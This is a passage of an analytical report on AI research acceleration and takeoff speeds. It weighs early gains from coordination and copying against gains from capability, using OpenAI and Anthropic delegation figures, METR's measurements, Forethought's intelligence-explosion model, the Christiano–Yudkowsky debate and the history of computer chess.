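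Managers can also redesign the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that the benefit of AI depends on where its steps fall in the process. For example, if AI can do five of ten steps and those five are consecutive, one check at the end may be enough, but if they alternate with people's steps, someone has to hand over and check the work repeatedly. Rearranging the steps is a better method that doesn't require human-level AI. This change may take a while to pay off, since in their model better AI can reduce the gains before it increases them.

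Plenty of good work on one task can also partly make up for a shortage on another. For example, a laboratory with few experienced researchers might run more experiments instead of choosing them as carefully. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes this substitution in a model of AI research. Under Amdahl's law, which allows no substitution, unlimited AI work on half of the tasks can at most double output, and unlimited work on 90 per cent of them can raise it at most tenfold. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about substitution, the limits are about 6 times and 370 times. If that assumption is right, projects could benefit a great deal before AI can do everything. But it comes from a model of the wider economy, and the range Tadepalli considers plausible includes no substitution at all, in which case Amdahl's limits apply.

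Some bottlenecks are physical. Astronomers book every minute of telescope time, so thinking twice as fast would not get them more of it. But Yudkowsky observes that most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that they are short of thinking rather than equipment. If equipment did become the main limit, people would have a strong reason to invest in improving it, but building equipment takes much longer than changing software.

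### Is communication a threshold that people have already crossed?

In a 2013 dialogue with an imagined critic, Yudkowsky asked whether better communication is a gain that a species gets only once. People, unlike chimpanzees, have landed on the Moon. People have better brains, but they are also far more numerous and communicate far better, so the more of their success we credit to numbers and language, the less we can credit to brains.

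The main argument that gains from better methods come late is that communication is useless without enough intelligence. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they probably wouldn't understand linear algebra even after a million years. Copies of a weak model that exchange internal states are in much the same position.

The critic replies that it took many people, not a single brain, to discover electricity and put it to use. Speech and writing let knowledge build up across people and over centuries. If building up knowledge this way is a threshold humanity has already crossed, nobody can gain by crossing it again. AI systems would communicate somewhat better than people, but would gain nothing like the advantage people have over chimpanzees.

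Yudkowsky answers that humanity could be only 1 per cent of the way over the threshold. People can talk, but they can't copy a complete skill from one brain to another or make a thousand telepathic Einsteins.

The critic then points out that the first 1 per cent may bring most of the return. Suppose that in a population of N people, each can build on a share c of what everyone else has worked out, and that progress depends on how much thinking one person can draw on. A simple formula for this is

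1 + c(N − 1)

If a hundred million people don't communicate, each has only their own thinking, and the result is 1. If c, the share of their thinking that they communicate, is 1 per cent, the result is about a million, and if c is 99 per cent, it is about 99 million. Going from 0 to 1 per cent therefore multiplies the result by about a million, while going from 1 to 99 per cent multiplies it by only 99, so about three-quarters of the gain on a logarithmic scale comes from the first step. Yudkowsky gives a similar comparison. A thousand people who share 1 per cent of their thinking can outperform a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything can't outperform a hundred million who share 1 per cent.

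This reply still allows an enormous later gain, a factor of 99, which AI systems could have even though humanity took the first step long ago. But the formula assumes that everyone's thinking is equally useful and that none of it is repeated, so the real factor would surely be smaller.

Yudkowsky also answers that the neat result depends on idealised assumptions, and that any noise or inefficiency would make it less clear-cut. He adds that the gains after the printing press seemed to him well above those from speech or writing, which is hard to explain if speech and writing had already brought most of the return. The printing press is suggestive evidence at best, because much else changed in the centuries between Gutenberg and the Industrial Revolution.

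He concludes that people have probably crossed some important thresholds, but that such a young species is unlikely to be 99 per cent of the way over them rather than 10 per cent or 0.03 per cent. He is extremely sceptical that no large thresholds remain. He also concedes that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute a one-time gain.

The exchange is about how much remains to be gained and doesn't settle when AI systems will gain it. If humanity is only 1 per cent of the way over, the final method multiplier could be very large. For most of that gain to come early, systems below human level would need to share knowledge almost completely and be able to use what they receive. If humanity is nearly all the way over, there is less to gain, and ordinary shared files may already provide much of that gain.

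### Facts that would decide between the two sides

Researchers could test the threshold idea with AI systems, which they can't do with human history. They could give copies of one model a fixed amount of computation, vary the share of one another's work that the copies can use, and see whether output levels off once that share reaches a few per cent. If output levels off there for weak models but keeps rising for strong ones, the remaining gains depend on ability.

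To find out whether better methods help strong models less than weak ones, researchers would have to give the strong models harder tasks, so that the maximum score doesn't limit their measured gains. It would also help to record how often agents at each level correct another agent's mistake and how often they persuade another agent to abandon a right answer, since these two rates determine whether discussion and review help.

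The bottleneck argument depends on how many hours people still work on each finished project. Suppose a project used to take a hundred hours of human work and now takes thirty, with AI doing the rest. Even if the AI's share took no time, the same people could finish projects at most 3.3 times as fast. If a company gave its agents much better methods and its projects finished no sooner, people or equipment would be the likely bottleneck. If the hours of human work per project fell quickly while the agents still couldn't do some of the tasks, better methods could speed up projects a lot before AI reached human level.

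## What does the automation of AI research show?

AI companies now give agents much of the work of building the next model. At Anthropic, models have recently been improving about twice as fast as they used to, and AI's help probably explains a good part of that. Early methodological gains would matter more in AI research than in any other field, because each better model can help build its successor. So far, the gains seem to come mostly from more capable models and from running many more of them. There is little sign yet that agents speed up research by coordinating better than people do.

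### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers the work that the company's researchers delegate to agents. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also depends on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports rates of 79 per cent for checking on training runs but only 25 per cent for complex code that serves finished models to users.

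OpenAI described how it judged tasks in an earlier report, in September. An AI classifier estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This probably excludes a lot of open-ended research, where it can take weeks to tell whether an idea was good. Researchers also choose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. If they had learned which tasks agents could handle, the success rate would have risen even with the same models. The published rates combine any such gain from method with the gain in ability from better models.

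Better models can make delegation worthwhile even if researchers don't change how they work. Suppose a researcher gives AI agents ten three-hour tasks, spends 45 minutes checking each result, and redoes the failures from scratch. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the agents save 6.9 hours but checking takes 7.5, so the researcher loses about half an hour. At 46 per cent, the agents save 13.8 hours, and the researcher gains more than six hours after checking.

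OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of agents. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and by October it was $2,400. Emberson finds the same pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. According to Udinmwen, the heaviest users use as much as $23,000 a day. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the day's peak. Most of this growth comes from extra computation and from agents' ability to work for long periods, both of which the method multiplier excludes.

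A smaller change at OpenAI looks more like a gain from method. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Asking an agent instead spares researchers the wait for an expert and saves the expert time. Under the early-gains argument, AI should remove this kind of lost time while it is still less able than people, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time is saved.

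### How much faster is research going?

Heavy use of agents doesn't prove that research is going faster. In a survey of how staff use AI, METR points out that people may use it for jobs that weren't worth doing before. Measures of speed therefore probably overstate the gain in value. METR also thought that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

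METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by running trials in which developers list jobs they need to do and may use AI for only some of them. Models from early 2025 slowed the developers down, but METR's progress report of February 2026 suggests that newer ones speed them up, probably because the models became more capable. Better agents also made the trials harder to run. Some developers stopped submitting the jobs AI does best because they dreaded having to do them by hand, which makes the measured speedup too small. One told METR they avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers worked with several agents at once, which made it unclear how long each job took.

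Kwa, a researcher at METR, instead tried to infer the gain from the growth in Anthropic's code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and half deciding what to code, by Amdahl's law even instant coding could only double their output. So if they write far more than twice as much code, either a lot of it is worth little or extra code can partly replace careful thought. Kwa concluded that AI had plausibly more than doubled what each researcher contributes. One version of Kwa's model, in which AI helps most with unimportant code, gives a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. Not all of Kwa's colleagues agree, and Kwa lists several reasons the figure could be too high. For example, AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same job, and some of the code may be only 5 to 20 per cent as valuable as what people used to write.

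Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to a measure Anthropic published and The Rundown AI reported. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The percentage is weighted by the hours people would need to do the work, and it doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. It also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

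The most direct measurement of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and tracked Anthropic's models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the models have improved 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly test tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on vaguer work could be smaller.

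Anthropic's own figures are similar. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Forecasters had expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who models research speed, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

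The share of the acceleration that AI caused is harder to establish. METR tentatively puts it at about 80 per cent, which on a logarithmic scale means that AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7 and everything else multiplied it by 1.1. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The index has also sped up before without much help from AI. According to Epoch AI, the best scores began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about the time companies started training models to reason at length. A good new idea from people can evidently speed up progress as much as AI now seems to.

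None of these measurements separates method from ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the models themselves were getting much better at AI research in the same months. To isolate the effect of method, a lab would have to keep using one model while its staff and agents changed how they worked, and no lab has published such a comparison.

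### Which gains came first

Companies could copy a model, run it all night and give every copy the same documents years before agents did much research. The timing suggests that these advantages did little to speed up research until models could finish an hour or two of work without going wrong. At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI still made only modest use of coding agents, and total agent runtime did not overtake human working time until June. A prediction in 2023 that easy copying would speed up research at once would have been about three years early.

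Agents first took over work that needs constant attention or quick answers. They do best at watching training runs, and OpenAI's staff say they excel at fixing problems with internal research systems. Agents then took on longer coding tasks, still with a lot of help. From January to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

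Of the skills that AI research requires, agents have gained judgement last. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August. In interviews, researchers complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

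This order partly supports the early-gains argument, because research sped up while people still set the direction, a possibility that METR had criticised Anthropic in February for overlooking. But the speed-up came only in the last year or so, with systems that were already close to human level on much of the work, so the gains did not come long before human level.

### Why better coordination needs many workers

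Economists often assume that the research output of N equally good workers is proportional to

N^λ

where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would get twice as much done. It is lower because of the parallelisation penalty, the loss of output per person as a group grows. The estimates from GitHub, in which doubling a team raised its output by 40 to 56 per cent, correspond to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.6.

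If AI workers coordinate well enough to raise λ from 0.4 to 0.6, output rises by a factor of N^0.6 / N^0.4, or N^0.2. The gain therefore depends heavily on the number of workers, N.

| Workers | Output if λ = 0.4 | Output if λ = 0.6 | Gain from better coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 63 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 251 | 3,981 | 16 |

Ten workers have little to gain from better coordination, because people in such a small group rarely get in one another's way. A lab therefore can't get large gains from coordination until it can put many useful copies of an AI system to work on one goal.

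The method multiplier is N^0.2, where N is the number of workers, both before human level and at the end. The 0.2 therefore cancels, and the early share is the logarithm of the early number of workers divided by the logarithm of the final number. If labs can coordinate 1,000 copies before human level and a million eventually, the early share is one half, which is the borderline. If they can coordinate only 10 before human level, with the same final number, it is one sixth.

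OpenAI already runs thousands of agents, but they mostly work in small groups. Most researchers direct a handful each and coordinate with colleagues through meetings and messages, as usual. For a group of four agents, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 would multiply output by only 1.3. There may also be fewer useful copies than there appear to be. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, points out that the first systems able to automate research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

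AI might not raise λ. Copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, so a thousand copies could repeat one another's experiments more often than a thousand people would.

The formula also helps interpret a hypothetical survey question in OpenAI's November report. The median respondent, out of 101, said they would trade 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If output were proportional to headcount, this would mean that agents make a team 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive. But with a λ of 0.4 to 0.6, a team that loses 40 per cent of its members loses only 18 to 26 per cent of its output, so agents would need to raise output by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 to compensate.

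### Forethought's software intelligence explosion

Forethought asks what would happen once AI can do all AI research, if the number of chips stayed the same. Better software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would improve the software further. Progress could then keep accelerating, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new improvement takes more work than the last.

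Forethought illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. The example starts with one researcher, whose first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take six and eighteen papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. The total time then never exceeds 8 months, however many doublings there are, though physical limits would eventually stop real software from doubling.

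Whether software progress accelerates depends on how much more research each doubling takes than the one before. Forethought expresses this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, meaning each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days.

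Past research gives a rough idea of r. Epoch AI estimated it at 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures mostly measure how much less computing power a program needs for the same result. Forethought believed that counting new capabilities as well would raise them, and its best guess was 1 to 4.

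Better coordination would also raise r, by raising λ. In the usual growth model, r equals λ/β, where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 increases r by half, which could take it from 0.8 to 1.2 and produce an intelligence explosion where progress would otherwise have slowed. A moderate improvement in method could therefore have an enormous effect, but only after AI has taken over nearly all the research. Until then, people still do part of the work, and better software doesn't increase their number.

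### Computing power for experiments

The main objection to Forethought's estimate is that researchers found those past improvements while their supply of chips was growing rapidly. Testing ideas requires training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If past progress came from having more chips, a million automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Forethought accepts that this could matter a great deal and lowers its best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2, so progress could either speed up or slow down.

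It also describes ways around the limit. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also test an idea on a small model and predict how it would perform on a large one. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 this way, using models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI workers could also monitor every experiment and stop it once they had learned what they needed. Agents are already good at monitoring training runs, so this saving could come before human-level AI.

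Greenblatt's model gives an idea of how much the limit matters today. It makes software progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If AI made researchers four times as productive and the lab had no extra computing power, progress would speed up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If it made them 2.5 times as productive, which is within Kwa's range, progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.7. This would make Kwa's estimate consistent with Anthropic's earlier statement that its overall speed-up was "well short of" 2.

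Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the model to dispute METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80 per cent of that acceleration. A company whose researchers become twice as productive has good reason to double their computing power, because otherwise they would lack the chips to test their ideas. Doubling both doubles progress, but labour accounts for only 55 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. AI's share would then be 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent, or 44 per cent. By this estimate, AI's direct help multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.3 rather than 1.7.

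Part of this disagreement is about whether to credit AI for the extra computing power, which Anthropic bought because AI had made it worth buying. Tadepalli's split also assumes that Anthropic could easily obtain the extra chips. If they were scarce or expensive, it would have added fewer, and AI would get more of the credit. The distinction still matters for the early-gains claim, because better methods cost little to copy, while chips are so expensive that a company can't keep doubling its supply every time its agents improve.

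An episode at OpenAI suggests that its researchers were short of computing power. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Work on other models grew by 17 per cent and took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. OpenAI calls computing power a limit that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic can keep buying chips during that time, which Forethought's scenario rules out.

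### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and the forecaster Eli Lifland proposed a thought experiment about this limit in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). They imagined three companies that use the same total computing power but have very different amounts of labour.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
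| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading lab | Typical mix at a leading lab | World's best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a lab whose AI workers think fifty times as fast as people. They do fifty years' worth of thinking in a year, but relative to that thinking, their chips run at one-fiftieth the speed.

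Most people expect the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one, despite its enormous number of chips. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal company would match its progress in at most a tenth of the year. If losing so much labour slows progress this much, gaining even more should speed it up a lot, so the automated company should be far ahead of the normal one. Anyone who thinks a lack of computing power would hold the automated company back has to explain why labour matters much less above the present level than below it.

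One possible explanation is that labs already hire enough people to keep their chips busy with worthwhile experiments. Having far fewer people would leave many chips idle or running badly chosen experiments, while having far more would make each experiment somewhat better planned without increasing the number of experiments. Greenblatt's formula can't test this explanation, because it applies the same exponent of 0.55 however much labour a lab has. Companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy with this balance in mind, so extra labour might stop helping at just the level today's labs have reached, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence.

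The slow company may also fail because training runs can't be sped up enough, however much labour it has. A run that takes three months on 10 million chips would have to finish in under two days on 500 million, which may be impossible because chips have to exchange so much data during training. The comparison would then exaggerate the value of extra thinking time, since some of the slow company's disadvantage would come from this limit on training speed.

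Even if the thought experiment is right, it gives the early-gains claim little support. Most of the automated company's advantages are speed, numbers and the talent of the world's best researchers, and that talent requires AI that has already reached human level in research. Method mainly affects how much the extra staff can add. With fifty times as many workers, labour would count for 4.8 times as much if λ were 0.4, and 10.5 times as much if it were 0.6. Improving coordination enough to raise λ from 0.4 to 0.6 would therefore slightly more than double the value of the company's labour, but somewhat less than double its progress if computing power also limits the work.

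## Would progress jump as AI systems pass human level?

If AI systems get most of their gains from better methods before they reach human level, progress is less likely to jump when they reach it, and AI will change the world sooner. Takeoff could still be fast, because ability can keep rising after those gains run out.

AI Impacts calls a jump a discontinuity and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose that rising ability doubles AI workers' output every year, and that better methods will eventually multiply it by 16. If the whole gain from methods arrives in the year AI reaches human level, output rises 32-fold that year. This would have taken five years at the earlier rate, so output ends the year four years ahead of the trend. If the gain instead arrives steadily over the eight years leading up to human level, output grows 2.8-fold in each of them and doesn't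 jump at the end. Two years before human level, AI workers then produce eight times as much as they would if the methods came late.

If the gains came early and ability kept rising at the same pace, growth would even slow at human level, from 2.8-fold a year to 2-fold. But that pace could change. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model in which early AI systems speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and systems near human level do most of the research. The last stages then take much less time than the early ones, although no single advance causes a jump. The software intelligence explosion that Forethought describes could also begin after AI workers had used up most of the gains from method.

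### Smooth progress can look sudden

Total output can accelerate sharply even if AI improves at a constant rate. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI can replace people at any work, so the economy's output is what people produce plus what AI produces. If AI's output triples every year and people's stays the same, the economy grows like this:

| Year | AI's output (people's = 1) | Total | Growth over the year |
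|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output changes little until year 3 and then booms, though AI's growth rate is no higher in year 5 than in year 2. If better methods had made AI workers nine times as productive from the start, AI would have matched people's output in year 2 instead of year 4. If the same ninefold gain arrived all at once in year 4, total output would jump from 2 to 10. The model leaves out tasks that only people can do, and these would hold total output back for longer.

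### Arguments for a jump, and AI Impacts' replies

Advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress are rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts had verified about five when it reviewed the reasons for expecting such an advance near AGI. It found none of those reasons compelling, though it considered the question open.

One reason progress might jump is that AI's skills are uneven, so a system just able to replace a person will probably be far better than people at some parts of the job. When such systems take over, performance on those parts could leap. AI Impacts replies that new technology rarely has to replace people in one go. For example, drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't suddenly make navigation better. If this argument were right, similar jumps should also occur whenever one process replaces another, but large discontinuities are uncommon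 even though such replacements happen often.

This reply applies to some methodological advantages better than others. People can already benefit from an agent that reads a whole project's documents or watches a training run overnight. But they can't join a team whose members exchange internal states, so that advantage won't be available until AI workers can do the job themselves. Even so, AI workers will become able to do different jobs at different times, which would spread the gain over years.

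Copying can amplify a jump that has some other cause, but it doesn't create one on its own. Once a company has built one human-level system, it can run a huge number of them, which looks like a sudden increase in the world's supply of intelligence. But AI Impacts points out that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but most of them already have a slightly worse one. Labs already run thousands of agents, so copies of the first human-level model would mostly replace copies of a slightly worse model.

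The reply depends on the older copies being nearly as useful as the new ones. In the earlier example of a researcher who checked every result, agents started saving time once their success rate passed 25 per cent, and the savings then grew gradually. At 26 per cent, they would have saved only about 20 minutes. They seemed to leap from useless to useful because their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent.

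Some thresholds are sharper. For example, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts answers with an example about guns. Suppose a bullet that travels at 500 metres a second is a hundred times as useful as a slower one. Gunmakers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the new gun would be far better but also far more expensive, and value for money would rise much less than speed. This argument holds only if developers can foresee the threshold. An AI company that doesn't know which missing skill is holding back its teams of agents can't invest in that skill in advance, so adding it later might bring a large gain at little cost.

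### Christiano and Yudkowsky on useful precursors

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether weaker AI systems would be useful before very powerful ones arrived. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that they would. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which should be able to do almost as much. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

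World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be very fast by historical standards. AI Impacts found that world output has almost always doubled over a period four times as long before doubling over the shorter one. The exceptions were a doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably one in the six thousand years before that.

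Yudkowsky agreed that powerful AI would have precursors but doubted that they would be proportionately useful. Nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 per cent slower. His clearest example is a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in the design makes an enormous difference to the result. If each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, a reaction that starts with one neutron produces about a thousand in total and dies out. If each produces 1.001, the reaction grows until something stops it.

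Yudkowsky also used the example of chimpanzees, which have most of the same brain machinery as people but far less than a tenth of their impact. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could greatly improve that ability. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expected them to find such changes earlier. Yudkowsky objected that this explains why AI might develop differently but gives no reason to expect a smooth path. AI Impacts raises the possibility that people owe their success mostly to language. If so, the human leap was largely methodological, and language models, which learn from human writing, already have much of what caused it.

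The disagreement matters for method because the answer affects when copying AI systems becomes valuable. If systems just short of general intelligence are nearly useless, running a thousand of them achieves little, and copying becomes valuable suddenly when they gain the last missing ability. Copying becomes valuable gradually if each generation is only slightly more useful than the last.

They also disagreed about whether the change would show up in the economy. Yudkowsky said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time was spent getting permission to sell it, so faster design would barely help. On this view, a powerful AI might arrive before its useful precursors had much effect on economic output. Christiano thought regulators were unlikely to block everything everywhere, and said AI could help make factories, solar panels, robots and computer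 chips.

AI research has fewer gatekeepers, and Christiano's prediction has been fairly accurate there. In 2021 he thought Codex, then a new coding assistant, was not yet useful, but he expected coding assistants to improve gradually and to speed up programming a great deal before AI transformed the world. He also expected AI to double the pace of AI research at some point. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is close to the doubling he expected, and the systems responsible still fall short of human-level general intelligence.

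This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view. He had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would surprise him much, and he listed a "super Codex" among the things that might appear before AGI. Christiano complained that a view that allows almost anything should get little credit when events fit it. But useful coding agents don't rule out a reactor-like threshold ahead, either.

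Christiano's own view allows for a very fast takeoff. He suggested that after AI first doubled the pace of research, the pace might double again in six months, then again in another three. If this pattern continued until it reached some physical limit, all the later doublings would fit into a single year. He also gave about a one in three chance to the kind of fast takeoff Yudkowsky expects, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

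### How computers overtook people at chess

Chess is one of Christiano's examples of gradual progress, and its history is long enough to show which methods came before machines passed the best human player and which came after. Most of these methods count as ability under this report's definitions, because they help one program choose a move. They are still a useful comparison because people can't use them in the same way.

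| Method | When chess programs began to use it |
|---|---|
| Searching huge numbers of positions | 1950s, with an emphasis on speed from the late 1970s |
| Storing positions already analysed, to avoid repeating work | 1960s |
| Opening books, which list good early moves | 1960s |
| Endgame tables, which give the correct result when few pieces remain | Late 1970s |
| Learning by self-play, at the highest level | 2017, with DeepMind's AlphaZero |
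| Neural networks that judge positions in leading conventional programs | 2020, with Stockfish |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Engineers had developed the first four methods well before then, while their programs were still weaker than the best players. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that early programmers tried to imitate human thinking. The program Chess 4.5 then showed that raw speed might work better, and the chess machine Belle reached the level of a national master in the early 1980s. Chess programmers therefore adopted methods that suited machines before their programs reached human-level play.

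Deep Blue's speed didn't make up for its weaker skills at first. When it played Kasparov in 1996, they were tied after four games, but by then he had identified its weaknesses, and he won the last two. In 1984 another fast program, Cray Blitz, had lost 4–0 to David Levy, a player of comparable strength who knew how to exploit its gaps. After the 1996 match, Hsu's team put as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible on Deep Blue's chips and treated speed as secondary. This supports the uneven-skills argument, because a machine already far faster than any person couldn't beat Kasparov in a match until its weakest skills had improved.

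The advantage also helped more with some tasks than others. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977 at blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Computers didn't beat a grandmaster at normal speed until 1988, or the world champion in a match until 1997.

### How fast was Deep Blue?

Sources give different speeds for Deep Blue, partly because IBM built two versions. Internet Chess Club (2025) reports that the 1996 machine, which had 256 chess chips, searched 200 million positions a second. Hsu, who designed the chips, gives that figure for the 1997 machine, which had 480. At the same rate per chip, the 1996 machine would have searched about 107 million. Hsu also says the 1997 machine searched close to 40 billion positions per move, which fits his figure, since 200 million a second for three minutes is 36 billion.

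Each chip in the 1997 Deep Blue could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, which gave the machine a theoretical maximum of about a billion, but in practice it reached only a fifth of that. To look 12 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, one processor searched the first four moves, which turned the current position into about a thousand. It shared these among 30 processors, which searched four moves further, and the chips searched the last four. Hsu thought that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times as fast, but his team chose to improve its chess knowledge instead. So when Deep Blue beat the world champion, it still had a sizeable speed gain available from dividing the work better.

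### Ratings before and after

The Elo system rates players by their results. A player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. An advantage of 100 points is worth a score of about 64 per cent.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates the best chess program of 1957 at about 800, a beginner's level. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the best human rating at the time, Kasparov's 2851. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558. The top program rating therefore rose by about 43 points a year in the 49 years before programs passed the best human rating, and by about 47 a year in the 14 years after.

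If human level is instead dated to Deep Blue's victory in 1997, and Deep Blue was about as strong as a player rated 2850, programs gained 51 rating points a year before the victory and 31 a year afterwards. With either date, progress didn't jump at human level, and about three-quarters of the total gain up to 2020 came before it. That fraction will fall if programs keep improving. Similarly, the share of methodological gains that comes before human level depends on the final multiplier, which nobody knows.

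These rates are approximate. The 1957 figure comes from an unsourced graph. The later machine ratings come from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which mostly plays programs against one another, so its scale may not match the scale used for human players. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses data from the same association, so it isn't an independent check.

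A program that gains 45 points a year and is now level with the champion should score about 63 per cent against the same player in two years and 93 per cent in ten. Ten years before drawing level, it would have scored 7 per cent. Although the headlines changed between 1996 and 1997, going from regular defeat to regular victory took about two decades. In Filan's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace, who runs AI Impacts, says that narrow skills often take decades to cross the human range, contrary to the common belief that AI moves quickly from mediocre to superhuman.

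### Hardware or software?

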